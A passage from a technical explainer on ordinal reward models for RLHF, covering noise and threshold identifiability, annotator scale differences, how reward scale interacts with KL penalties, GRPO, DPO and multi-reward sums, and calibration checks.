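Stopping training early also limits the scale. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies a case that resembles reward modelling, where the labels are noisy but the model has enough parameters to separate the training data anyway. The paper proves that gradient descent with a well-chosen stopping time gives predicted probabilities that approach the true ones as the dataset grows. If training continues indefinitely, the expected loss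 on new data becomes infinite, and the predicted probabilities stay wrong however much data there is.

Early stopping and L2 penalties are closely related. Wu and colleagues show that, for a wide class of convex problems, each stopping time of gradient descent has a corresponding L2 penalty strength for which the ratio of the two weight vectors' lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415 and the angle between them is at most 45 degrees. *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* (2020) shows that in linear classification, the direction of the weights converges under gradient descent only if the L2-constrained solutions approach the same direction as the limit on the size of the weights is relaxed. These comparisons assume an L2 restriction on all the weights, so they don't carry over directly to a penalty on the thresholds alone.

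The stopping time in the theorem of Wu and colleagues depends on the true parameters, which a developer doesn't know. The developer can instead stop training when the negative log-likelihood on held-out labels is lowest, and can use the same measure to choose λ.

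## Can each prompt or annotator have its own scale?

A model can give each prompt or annotator its own noise scale or thresholds. But labels can determine these scales only if something stays the same across prompts or annotators, such as the thresholds or the reward differences of pairs that every annotator grades. Most prompts in public datasets have only one pair of responses, so developers have to pool information across prompts, and the resulting scales may reflect more than annotator noise.

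### Noise that differs between prompts

Annotators may be less consistent about a vague request than about one with clear instructions. Khorasani and colleagues allow for this by letting the noise scale q depend on the prompt. Binary labels still identify only the ratio s/q, and because q can now vary by prompt, we can't use them to tell whether the reward difference is larger on one prompt than on another.

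Graded labels can identify a separate noise scale for each prompt if all prompts share the same thresholds. In the ordered logit, the log-odds at two neighbouring thresholds differ by the threshold gap divided by the prompt's noise scale, q. In the running example, these differences are 1.5, 1 and 1.5. If they are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.75 for another prompt, its noise scale must be twice as large. One pair per prompt is enough in principle, though it would need many independent judgements.

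The overall scale is still arbitrary. *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing* (Padgett, 2026) describes two ways to set it for groups of survey respondents who share thresholds but differ in spread. The analyst can fix one group's spread at 1 or make the logarithms of the spreads sum to zero. Either convention also works for prompts.

### When known margins identify a prompt's scale

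Khorasani and colleagues study a model that uses only one margin per comparison. They work with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. The reward of a response is based on how much more probable the response is under the trained model than under a reference model. Each comparison has a known margin m, which depends on the annotator's grade, and a score

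t = (s − m) / q,

where s is the preferred response's reward minus the other's. Their Theorem 4.1 says when the scores for one prompt determine q and all the reward differences, if each response can have any reward. They do so if and only if the margins cannot be written as differences of one number per response. In other words, there must be no function h for which m = h(preferred) − h(other) in every comparison.

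To see why, suppose that rewards r with noise scale q give the same scores as rewards r′ with noise scale q′, and let c = q′/q. Equating the scores gives

s′ = cs + (1 − c)m

for every comparison. If c is not 1, then m = (s′ − cs)/(1 − c). Since s and s′ are both differences of rewards, m is a difference too, with h = (r′ − cr)/(1 − c). So if no such h exists, c must be 1. If h does exist, then for any positive c, the rewards cr + (1 − c)h and the noise scale cq reproduce all the scores.

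For example, let responses A, B and C have rewards 4, 2 and 0, with q = 2. Annotators compare A with B, B with C, and A with C, and the margins are 1, 1 and 3. All three scores are then 0.5. The first two reward differences minus the third equal zero, whatever the rewards are, so the same combination of scores depends only on the margins and q:

0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = −(1 + 1 − 3) / q.

This gives q = 2. If the third margin were 2, the scores would be 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Both sides would then be zero, so any q would fit. For example, rewards of 6, 3 and 0 with q = 4 give the same scores.

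Margins of 1, 1 and 2 can't identify the scale because they add up perfectly. They match the differences between scores of 2, 1 and 0 for the responses, and those scores can be added to the rewards in any proportion. Three margins of 1 would identify the scale. Margins that almost cancel are of little use because small errors in the scores then cause large errors in q. An error of 0.1 in the combined score changes 1/q by 0.1 if the combined margin is 1, but by 1 if the combined margin is 0.1.

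A single comparison never identifies q, because h can equal m for the preferred response and 0 for the other. Two comparisons of the same pair with different margins identify it, because subtracting one score from the other removes s. This is why one pair was enough in the ordered logit with shared thresholds. Each threshold in that model acts as a separate margin for the same reward difference, but the margins are known only up to the overall scale.

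The theorem also assumes that we know the scores, which the labels don't contain. Estimating a score would require repeated judgements of whether a preference exceeds a given margin.

### How often the HelpSteer data meet the condition

Khorasani and colleagues checked this condition in the same HelpSteer comparisons in which they found almost no cycles. No HelpSteer2 prompt meets it, because all but one have only one distinct pair of responses, and the other has two pairs that share no response.

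In HelpSteer3, 22,112 of the 22,756 prompts have one distinct pair and 644 have several. The condition holds for 12 prompts. Eleven of them have the same pair with different grades, and the twelfth has the dataset's only cycle. There are many more comparisons than prompts in HelpSteer3, but repeating a pair with the same grade doesn't help. (Each dataset also has one comparison of a response with itself, which the counts exclude. A nonzero margin there would technically identify q, because the reward difference has to be zero.)

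Despite these counts, the individual votes behind each averaged label could still provide information about noise to a model with shared thresholds.

### Pooling across prompts

Because they can't estimate a separate q for each prompt, Khorasani and colleagues train a small network to predict q from features of the prompt. They first divide the prompts into five groups and train five auxiliary language models with q = 1, each on four of the groups. Each auxiliary model provides reward differences for the group it was not trained on. They then train the small network on all these reward differences and their margins, and freeze it before training the final language model. The predicted q must stay between 0.5 and 2 and have a geometric mean of 1 across prompts, and a penalty on (log q)² pulls it towards 1.

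The loss for a comparison is −log σ((s − m)/q). A smaller q lowers the loss when s exceeds the margin m, and a larger q lowers it when s falls short. The network therefore gives a large q to the kinds of prompts on which the auxiliary models tend to fall short. Inconsistent annotators, a difficult task or some other error in the auxiliary models could cause the shortfall, so Khorasani and colleagues don't claim that the fitted q recovers the annotators' noise.

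They give two constructed examples of how q can be misleading. In the first, two prompts have the same margins and the same reward differences per token, but response lengths vary more for one, and that prompt gets a larger q. Dividing each response's reward by its length removes this effect. In the second, each of two prompts has one comparison whose reward difference exceeds the margin by 0.55. With a penalty weight of 0.01, raising one q and lowering the other by the same factor reduces the loss, so the method can assign different scales to prompts with identical data.

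The fitted scales still seem useful for training. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with learned scales and length normalisation won 65.3% of comparisons against ordinary DPO on 800 HelpSteer3 prompts, with a separate reward model as judge. The same method with q = 1 won 56.6%. This is evidence that weighting prompts differently can improve a language model, regardless of what the weights measure.

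### Thresholds that differ between prompts

If every prompt can have its own thresholds and noise, changes in the thresholds can offset any change in scale, so each prompt has its own arbitrary common scale factor. When a prompt's threshold gaps look narrow relative to the noise, a developer can't tell whether annotators found the prompt confusing or needed less of a difference to call a response "much better". Keeping one threshold gap the same for all prompts would resolve this, even if the other gaps varied.

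The same problem arises if annotators judge differences relative to their own uncertainty, calling a response "much better" only when the difference is large compared with how unsure they feel about the prompt. The thresholds are then proportional to q, so q cancels when we divide by it and only s/q remains, as with binary labels. Khorasani and colleagues derive one training loss from this assumption and another from thresholds in fixed reward units. With an 8-billion-parameter model and no length normalisation, training with the fixed-threshold loss produced more wins against ordinary DPO than training with the other loss. With a 1-billion-parameter model, which loss did better depended on the test prompts. We can't determine from win rates which assumption describes the annotators.

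### Annotators who favour extreme labels

Some people choose the ends of a rating scale more often than others. *How Extreme Is It Anyways?* (Schoenmakers, Tijmstra and colleagues, 2026) defines extreme response style as a tendency to do this that is partly independent of the question's content. Standard models for ordinal answers assume that everyone has the same thresholds, but *Differences in response-scale usage are ubiquitous in cross-country comparisons* describes extensions in which thresholds vary between people. *Accounting for response styles in rating data using IRT and IRTree models* illustrates how an extreme style appears in these models as outer thresholds that lie closer together.

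An annotator who often chooses "much better" may have narrow threshold gaps, but could also have strong preferences or low noise. To compare these explanations, let an annotator's reward difference be a times the shared difference s, let the thresholds be b times the shared ones, and let the noise scale be q. The probability of a label below ζ_k is then

σ((bζ_k − as) / q).

The table shows how often an annotator chooses either extreme label, −2 or +2, when the shared thresholds are ±0.5 and ±2.

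| Annotator | a | b | q | s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 1 | 1 | 1 | 24% | 32% | 74% |
| Narrow gaps | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 54% | 62% | 90% |
| Strong preferences | 2 | 1 | 1 | 24% | 52% | 98% |
| Low noise | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 4% | 12% | 88% |

Pairs of equally good responses are especially useful for distinguishing between narrow threshold gaps, strong preferences and low noise. On these pairs, narrow gaps more than double the share of extreme labels, strong preferences don't change it, and low noise reduces it almost to zero. Low noise makes extreme labels more common only when the reward difference is beyond the outer threshold. So someone who gives extreme labels to close pairs is unlikely to be an unusually consistent annotator with ordinary thresholds.

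However, the labels determine only the ratios a/q and b/q. Doubling both the preferences and the noise (a = 2, b = 1, q = 2) therefore gives the same probabilities as the "Narrow gaps" row for every pair, so more labels can't separate the two explanations.

If each annotator labels different pairs, we can estimate that person's threshold gaps and reward differences relative to noise, but we can't tell whether they have strong preferences or just received pairs with larger differences. Shared pairs let us tell, because we can use other annotators' labels to estimate how large the differences usually are. We can then identify a/q and b/q relative to a typical annotator, where a scales the person's reward differences, b scales their thresholds, and q scales their noise. To separate a, b and q, we need one more assumption. If everyone has the same thresholds, then b = 1, which determines q and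 then a. If everyone has the same reward differences, then a = 1, which determines q and then b.

Most reward models have a single reward function and so set a = 1. If such a model has separate thresholds and noise for each annotator, the annotator with strong preferences gets half the usual noise and threshold gaps half as wide. This fits the labels perfectly, but the interpretation is wrong. With a = 1 and shared thresholds, the model can't fit these labels.

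Binary labels identify only the ratio a/q. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes models in which this ratio is a "rationality" parameter that multiplies the reward difference. An annotator can have a high value because they are careful or expert, as the name suggests, or because they feel strongly. *Tree-Structured Scale Effects in Binary and Ordinal Regression* (2019) describes the same confusion between strong effects and low noise in ordinal regression generally.

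Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, predict this multiplier from information about the annotator, such as age or other demographics. They fix part of the formula in advance. Otherwise, doubling all the multipliers and halving all the rewards would leave the predictions unchanged. So would reversing the signs of all the rewards and multipliers, since a multiplier can be negative for annotators who tend to prefer the worse response. The fixed part prevents such changes only if the learned part can't reproduce it. For example, if the multiplier is 1 + γx, where x describes the annotator and γ is learned, someone with x = 0 always has a multiplier of 1. Adding a learned constant would make the scale arbitrary again.

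### What shared items add

Survey researchers use shared items to compare people who interpret a scale differently. *An extended hierarchical ordered probit model robust to heteroskedastic vignette perceptions* (Huang, Wang and Zheng, 2021) studies surveys in which people rate their own eyesight and that of a fictional person, Eddy, who needs a magnifying glass to read small print. Everyone reads the same description, so different ratings of Eddy suggest different thresholds. The method works only if each person uses the same thresholds for Eddy as for themselves, and everyone perceives Eddy's eyesight in the same way apart from random error.

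For a reward model, the equivalent would be a set of calibration pairs that every annotator grades. We would have to assume that all annotators perceive the same reward differences in those pairs, and that each annotator applies the same thresholds to them as to the rest of their work. The first assumption is more plausible for a pair in which one response contains a clear factual error than for a pair of poems.

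People may also be less certain about some shared items than about others. Huang and colleagues let the noise in a vignette rating grow with the distance between the respondent's condition and the one described, because a young person with perfect eyesight may struggle to judge the difficulties of the person in the vignette. A programmer may likewise grade a pair of coding answers more consistently than someone who can't read code. If the model assumes equal noise for both annotators, this difference in expertise may appear as a difference in their estimated thresholds.

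Without shared items, real differences between groups can be hard to separate from differences in how people use the scale. Padgett applied the ordered probit to a single question about happiness in several countries. Responses were relatively high in Indonesia, but the data couldn't show whether Indonesians were happier or just tended to give higher answers. In India, the answers distinguished less sharply between happier and less happy people, which could also mean that Indians varied more in how they responded.

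Shared items can also place new raters on an existing scale. *Rating the Raters* (2026) compares nine language models with human raters of hate speech. The study first uses human ratings alone to estimate how hateful each comment is and how readily people endorse each question. It then holds these values fixed and estimates the models' severity and thresholds. All nine models flagged content more readily than the median human rater. The equation has no separate noise scale for each rater, so it can't show whether some models were more consistent than others.

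Binary comparisons avoid the problem of different grade boundaries but discard information about strength. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had five experts rate each of 150 Chinese paintings from 1 to 5 and also compare pairs of paintings by choosing a winner or a tie. The experts' rankings agreed more when based on comparisons (0.795 on a scale from 0 to 1) than when based on ratings (0.697). Differences in thresholds may explain only part of this gap, because narrower or wider thresholds can change which paintings are tied but can't reverse the order of anyone's ratings.

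### A slope and an offset for each rater

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, tested rater-specific scales on PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries scored language model responses from 0 to 100. Raj keeps one reward model for everyone and converts its output into a predicted score for each person:

score = slope × reward + offset.

Some raters have only six scores, so estimating each rater's line separately would be unreliable. PEBS instead moves each rater's slope and offset towards the average. The weight on the individual estimate is τ²/(τ² + V), where τ² measures how much raters really differ and V measures the uncertainty of that rater's estimate. Estimates for raters with few scores end up close to the average.

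Each of the 1,394 raters was given a separate line, adjusted towards the average. The typical error on held-out scores was 23.33 points, 8.58% lower than the 25.52 points from a single line for everyone. Without the adjustment, separate lines had an error of 23.73 points. The adjusted lines needed about five scores per person to improve on the single line, and were worse with about three. They made predictions less accurate for 28.1% of raters.

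The share of pairs ranked correctly stayed at 68.34%. This is what we would expect, since a positive slope preserves the order of the rewards. (One of the 1,394 fitted slopes was slightly negative, but this didn't affect the measured accuracy.)

Most of the improvement came from the offsets. Adjusting them alone reduced the error by 7.46%, while adjusting the slopes alone reduced it by 0.74%. An offset is a person's tendency to score everything high or low, and it cancels when the same person compares two responses. The large gain on 0–100 scores therefore doesn't imply a similar gain for graded comparisons. On MultiPref, a dataset of ordinal preferences, the improvement was only 0.47%, although Raj's formula predicted 17.96%. Raj attributes the discrepancy to the formula's assumption that variation is normally distributed, which doesn't suit ordinal labels.

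The slopes seem to matter for predicted probabilities. PEBS reduced the negative log-likelihood of held-out preferences by 5.7%, although the median change was close to zero. Offsets cancel in these comparisons, so the improvement must come from the slopes, even though Raj links it to raters with unusual offsets. But a person's slope reflects both how they use the scale and how well the reward model captures their tastes. If the model captures their tastes poorly, their scores will rise less with the predicted reward, so the slope will be smaller.

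Demographic information was a poor substitute for individual estimates. Of six characteristics, only gender had a statistically reliable association with the offsets, and it explained less than 2% of their variation. This is a reason to be cautious about predicting annotators' scales from their backgrounds, as Liu and colleagues do, although PRISM scores and binary choices may behave differently.

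An ordinal reward model could use the same approach by multiplying the shared thresholds by one positive number per annotator and pulling that number towards 1. This would require individual labels with stable annotator identities, so the averaged HelpSteer labels aren't suitable.

### Shifted and random labels

Afsharrad and colleagues tested whether learned thresholds are robust to label errors. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on altered versions of HelpSteer2, using symmetric thresholds and the negative log-likelihood loss. In one version, they moved labels one level up or down with equal probability, keeping them within the scale. In the other, they replaced labels with random ones. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench and RM-Bench.

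| Labels altered | Shifted, RewardBench | Shifted, RM-Bench | Random, RewardBench | Random, RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0.654 | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 0.828 | 0.673 | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 0.829 | 0.669 | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 0.808 | 0.655 | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 0.846 | 0.647 | 0.532 | 0.452 |

Shifting labels by one level, even all of them, barely affected the results. Each label was equally likely to move up or down, so the errors were random and there was no consistent bias for the thresholds to absorb. Afsharrad and colleagues nevertheless call the shifts systematic and conclude that the thresholds absorbed the bias.

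A simpler explanation for the stable accuracy is that a one-level shift never reverses a preference. A label of +1, for example, becomes 0 or +2. The benchmarks measure only which response gets the higher reward, so they are not very sensitive to errors in strength. Accuracy on predicted levels also stayed nearly constant on clean validation data, which is compatible with random noise too. When q is fixed at 1, such noise mainly shrinks rewards and thresholds together, so it hardly affects the interval rule.

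Thresholds could compensate for some kinds of consistent bias. If all annotators chose labels one level too far from zero, symmetric thresholds could move inwards. Symmetric thresholds could not correct for all annotators shifting their labels towards the first response, because that bias would affect positive and negative labels differently. If only some annotators exaggerated, shared thresholds would be a compromise that fitted neither group well. A developer could test this last case on individual labels by moving the labels of half the annotators one level away from zero, then comparing shared thresholds with annotator-specific ones on held-out labels from both groups.

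## Does the absolute scale matter when the reward is used?

Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number never changes which response to a prompt scores highest, but it changes the outcome of reinforcement learning with a fixed penalty. A developer can correct for this by retuning the penalty, but retuning is not enough if the factor differs between prompts, or between reward models whose scores the developer adds together.

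Skalse and colleagues give a general test for whether ambiguity in the reward function matters. When the data cannot distinguish two reward functions, the ambiguity is harmless for a particular use if both lead to the same result. The table applies this test to rescaled rewards.

| Use of the reward | Same factor for every prompt | Different factor for each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking responses to one prompt | No effect | No effect |
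| Training with a fixed penalty coefficient | Retuning the coefficient corrects it | No single coefficient corrects it |
| Training on rewards divided by their spread within each prompt | No effect | No effect |
| Accepting answers above a fixed reward | Moving the cut-off corrects it | No single cut-off corrects it |

In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. Any increasing transformation of the rewards leaves this choice unchanged, even if the transformation differs between prompts. Increasing n makes the selection favour high rewards more strongly, whatever the reward scale. If a reward model's scale grew throughout training, dividing its rewards by a positive factor would therefore not change which responses are selected.

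### Reward scale and the penalty coefficient

In RLHF, developers usually penalise the language model for moving away from a reference policy, typically the same model before reinforcement learning. A policy π assigns a probability to each response to a prompt. Training maximises

E[r] − β KL(π, π_ref),

where E[r] is the policy's average reward and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's responses. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. If we multiply every reward by c, the objective becomes

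c E[r] − β KL = c (E[r] − (β/c) KL).

The factor c in front doesn't affect which policy is best, so multiplying the reward by c has the same effect on the best policy as dividing β by c.

Suppose that a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and that A's reward is higher by s. Let p be the probability of A under the new policy and p₀ its probability under the reference. Setting the derivative of the objective with respect to p to zero gives

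log(p / (1 − p)) = log(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) + s/β.

The table shows the result when the reference policy chooses A 20% of the time and s = 1 before rescaling.

| c | β | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 1 | 65% |
| 5 | 1 | 97% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 97% |
| 5 | 5 | 40% |

With more responses, the best policy is proportional to π_ref exp(r/β). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, points out that as β approaches zero, this policy concentrates on the highest-reward responses that the reference policy can produce. A very large c has the same effect. On separable data, training a reward model for longer can double its scale. If the developer then keeps the old β, the best policy changes as if β had been halved, even though the new reward model ranks every response as before.

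Some training procedures correct for this automatically. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), developers often adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target. If the rewards double, β ends up twice as large and the best policy stays the same.

The equivalence concerns the best policy, which training may not reach. Multiplying both r and β by c multiplies the gradient by c, so plain gradient descent takes steps c times as long. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a related case, in which developers periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. If each round reaches its optimum, k rounds give the same policy as one round with β/k. In the experiments, the two methods achieved similar learned rewards, but replacing the reference led to a significantly higher true reward.

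### Normalising within a group of samples

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several responses to the same prompt and turns each reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

When advantages are computed by subtracting the mean of a prompt's rewards and dividing by their standard deviation, rewards of 1, 2 and 6 have advantages of −0.93, −0.46 and 1.39, and so do rewards of 10, 20 and 60. The division removes any factor common to the prompt's rewards, including one that applies only to that prompt. Dividing all rewards by one standard deviation, computed across prompts, would remove a global factor but leave the differences in scale between prompts.

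Subtracting the mean alone does not remove the factor, because the advantages would be −2, −1 and 3 in the first case and −20, −10 and 30 in the second. Clipping at a fixed value makes the scale matter more. With a limit of 5, the first group becomes 1, 2 and 5, but all three rewards in the second group become 5, so the policy can't learn from their differences.

Normalising within a group also discards information that an ordinal reward model is meant to provide. In a group of two, the response with the higher reward has an advantage of 1 and the other −1, however large the difference between their rewards. Larger groups preserve the relative distances between rewards for the same prompt, but not how large those distances are compared with those for other prompts. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that in very large groups, dividing by the standard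 deviation has the same effect as multiplying β by that standard deviation. The penalty is therefore weakest on prompts where the sampled responses have similar rewards.

Vojnovic and Yun also derive the policy that GRPO converges to when there are two possible answers and the groups are very large. GRPO's penalty behaves somewhat differently from the usual one, so the earlier formula doesn't apply. If the reference policy gives the better answer 20% of the time and β = 1, the trained policy gives it 67% of the time, whether its reward is higher by 0.01 or by 100. With β = 0.04, which they cite as the default in a popular training library, the figure is 99.9%.

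### Adding rewards from several models

Suppose response A scores 2 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, while B scores 0 and 1. A has the higher total, 2 to 1. Multiplying the safety model's scores by three puts B ahead, 3 to 2. Rescaling one model can therefore change even best-of-n selection when the developer ranks responses by the sum of their scores.

Dividing the sum by its standard deviation doesn't solve this problem. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) calculate the correlation between GRPO's advantages and each reward in a sum. If the rewards are uncorrelated, this equals the reward's standard deviation divided by that of the total. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the policy learns almost entirely from the second.

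They tested this on translation from English to Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. The readability scores varied more. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90, while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese characters. Another language model, used as a judge, preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's only 35.6% of the time.

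Their method, MO-GRPO, normalises each reward within the group before adding the rewards together. With this change, accuracy rose to 0.66 and readability to 0.69, and the judge preferred the new translations 68.8% of the time. For the other two models they trained on this task, both ordinary GRPO and MO-GRPO beat the original model, MO-GRPO by a larger margin.

Giving each reward equal influence isn't always right. If all the translations in a group are about equally accurate, normalisation enlarges tiny differences in accuracy until they count as much as large differences in readability. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) instead normalises each reward with statistics computed once, from responses sampled before reinforcement learning starts. This also prevents the relative weights from shifting as the policy changes.

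With ordinal reward models, a developer could use the first positive threshold as another common unit, dividing each model's rewards by its own threshold before adding them. The developer would still have to decide how much helpfulness is worth a given loss of safety.

### Fixed cut-offs

Suppose an application accepts any answer with a reward above 3. If a new reward model doubles every reward, the ranking stays the same, but the application will now accept answers that used to score above 1.5. Raising the cut-off to 6 restores the old behaviour. However, comparisons within prompts don't determine the constant added to each prompt's rewards, so the same cut-off may still be stricter on one prompt than on another.

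Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025) encountered this problem in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* when deciding how many responses to generate. They found large differences in median reward across 100 prompts and concluded that a fixed threshold was inadequate because reward scales vary. But the medians could equally differ because each prompt's rewards are shifted by a different constant, with no difference in scale.

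Their solution is to compare each response with the 99th percentile of rewards for the same prompt and use the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the distance from this benchmark into an acceptance rate. The method matched the reward of best-of-n selection with 15–35% fewer responses on average. The percentile adapts to each prompt's constant and scale, but the Bradley-Terry formula uses the reward difference, so rescaling the rewards still changes the acceptance rate of a response below the benchmark.

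Scale also matters whenever a developer weighs reward against cost. In the simplest version of the stopping problem, the best policy is to generate responses until one has a reward above τ, the value at which the expected improvement from one more response equals its cost. If rewards follow an exponential distribution with mean μ and each response costs d, a new response exceeds τ with probability d/μ, so the developer generates μ/d responses on average. Doubling the rewards without changing the cost doubles this average, even though the ranking of the responses stays the same.

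An ordinal reward model allows a cut-off that avoids both problems. The application could accept an answer only if its reward exceeds that of a baseline response to the same prompt by at least ζ_1. A constant added to every reward for that prompt cancels in the difference, and if training multiplies the rewards and ζ_1 by the same factor, the decision stays the same.

### Scale that differs between prompts

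A single β cannot correct for a reward scale that varies between prompts. Suppose two prompts both match the two-response example, except that the reward model's scale is five times as large on the second. With β = 1, the policy gives the better response 40% of the time on the first prompt and 97% on the second. Raising β to 5 lowers the second to 40%, but it also lowers the first to 23%, barely above the reference policy's 20%.

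In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) remove such differences by replacing each reward with a rank. A response that scores higher than 90% of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt gets 0.9. They show that training on these ranks with the usual penalty maximises the new policy's win rate against the reference policy, as judged by the reward model, minus that penalty. In their experiments, the method performed about as well as the best existing methods on this kind of win rate, and better on some tasks.

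Ranks are a good choice if differences in scale arise by accident during training. But a prompt may have small reward differences because its responses are about equally good, or because annotators judged such prompts inconsistently. A developer might then want the policy to change less on that prompt, but ranks would prevent this. Dividing by the standard deviation within each group has the same drawback.

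### The coefficient β in direct preference optimization

In direct preference optimization (DPO), the question of scale returns in the coefficient β. Let a response's log-ratio be log(π/π_ref), and let A be the log-ratio of the first response minus that of the second. DPO treats βA as the reward difference s and puts it into the Bradley-Terry formula. If annotators prefer the first response with probability p, the loss is lowest when

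βA = log(p / (1 − p)).

The labels determine the product βA, and the developer's choice of β determines how far the policy moves. When p = 0.73, βA = 1. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the first response relative to the second by e², or about 7. With β = 0.1, it multiplies them by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If we add a noise scale q to the model, only β/q matters, so halving β has the same effect as assuming that annotators are twice as noisy.

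Afsharrad and colleagues propose an ordinal version of DPO but leave testing it to future work. They replace s with βA in both their losses, train the thresholds together with the policy, and keep the L2 penalty on the thresholds. Learned thresholds would not determine β, because doubling β and halving A leaves every label probability unchanged.

However, thresholds would limit how far weak preferences move the policy. In ordinary DPO, the loss on a pair with a single label keeps falling as A increases. With fixed thresholds, the ordinal loss for a "slightly better" label would start to rise once βA passed the midpoint of the label's interval.

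If the thresholds are free and the data are separable, this limit can move outwards. Afsharrad and colleagues say that their theorem on unbounded solutions also applies to DPO. It does if the policy can take any form, because replacing π with a policy proportional to π_ref (π/π_ref)^c multiplies every A by c. A real network has no single layer that produces this change exactly, but training could still approach it.

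Growth in the scale would have more serious consequences in DPO than in a reward model. With a reward model, the developer can compensate by raising β before reinforcement learning. In DPO, the growth moves the policy itself further from the reference. As in a reward model, penalising the thresholds would restrain the growth for inner levels but not for pairs with the strongest label.

In the closest experiments, Chen and colleagues added ties to DPO with a fixed threshold and tested it on translation and summarisation. Ordinary DPO performed worse when tied pairs were added as if they were clear preferences. The version with a tie threshold could use the same pairs without this loss, and its policy stayed closer to the reference policy. Level 0 would probably have a similar effect in ordinal DPO, because a tie pulls A towards zero. But Chen and colleagues constructed their ties from automatic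 scores and model rewards, so the experiments don't show how the method handles human grades.

Khorasani and colleagues used human grades, with fixed margins of 1, 2 and 3 multiplied by a constant. On 800 HelpSteer3 prompts, DPO with these margins won 54.8% of comparisons against ordinary DPO for an 8-billion-parameter model, and 50.6% for a 1-billion-parameter model, which is too close to 50% to show a benefit. An experiment with learned thresholds would also have to track the policy's divergence from the reference, because the thresholds could stop changing while the log-ratios of the most strongly preferred responses kept growing.

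## How can predicted strengths of preference be checked for calibration?

An ordinal reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the labels occur in held-out pairs, which are pairs not used in training. For example, among held-out pairs where the model predicts a 0.7 probability of a label of +1 or higher, about 70% should have such a label. The same should hold for every other probability and threshold. In the ordered logit, the probability of a label above ζ_k is σ(s − ζ_k), so this check tests the rewards, thresholds and noise scale together.

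Suppose annotators follow the running example, with thresholds at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, but training has doubled the model's rewards and thresholds while the noise scale stayed at 1. The table compares the doubled model's predictions with the annotators' labels for a pair whose true reward difference is 1.

| Label | Predicted share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| −1 or higher | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 0 or higher | 95.3% | 81.8% |
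| +1 or higher | 73.1% | 62.2% |
| +2 | 11.9% | 26.9% |

Every prediction is too close to 0% or 100%, so the doubled model is overconfident.

### Why to check thresholds instead of exact levels

*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs et al., 2026) explains two kinds of calibration with weather forecasts. One forecast gives sun, rain and snow probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. If both forecasts are equally common, and it rains on 20% of the days with the first and 40% of the days with the second, it rains on 30% of days overall. The forecasts are then weakly calibrated for rain, because the overall rate matches the predicted 0.3, but they are not strongly calibrated, because the rate is not 30% for either forecast taken separately.

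Checking the probability of each exact level can hide errors in the same way. In the running example, level +1 has a probability of 0.29 at both s = 0.25 and s = 2.25, so too many +1 labels in one group could offset too few in the other. The probability of a label above a given threshold always rises with s. So if all pairs share the same thresholds and noise scale, pairs with equal probabilities at one threshold have the same reward difference and the same probability for every level. Calibration at all thresholds is then equivalent to strong calibration.

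A calibration check across all prompts averages over different kinds of prompt, so it could miss that a model is overconfident about poems and underconfident about code. The check is therefore worth repeating within each domain.

### What accuracy leaves out

Afsharrad and colleagues report three measures for predicted strength: exact accuracy, accuracy within one level, and mean absolute error. All three compare the label with a single predicted level and don't use the predicted probabilities.

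Under the interval rule, these measures also can't detect a wrong common scale, because rescaling the rewards and thresholds together never changes the predicted level. For the pair in the table, the original model and the doubled model both predict +1, so each is expected to be exactly right 35% of the time and within one level 82% of the time, with an average error of 0.88 levels. Multiplying the rewards and thresholds by 100 would give the same three results, although the model would then assign +1 a probability of nearly 1.

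A model can be calibrated but useless for ranking. This would happen if it gave every response the same reward and its thresholds were fitted to the overall label frequencies.

Afsharrad and colleagues call their ordinal model better calibrated because its ranking errors are smaller. On RewardBench, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on HelpSteer2 misranked 433 pairs, by 3.83 reward units on average and by up to 20. The ordinal model misranked 282 pairs, by 0.50 on average and by at most 2.5. An error of 20 is certainly overconfident, since it gives the correct ranking a probability of σ(−20), or about two in a billion. But small errors could come from an underconfident model. Dividing all rewards by ten would also make the errors ten times smaller, and the L2 penalty on the thresholds pushes the scale down. The ordinal model misranked 282 of 2,985 pairs, so if it is calibrated, its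 average confidence in the response it ranks higher should be about 91%. Checking this requires the reward differences of the correctly ranked pairs too.

### Preparing the held-out labels

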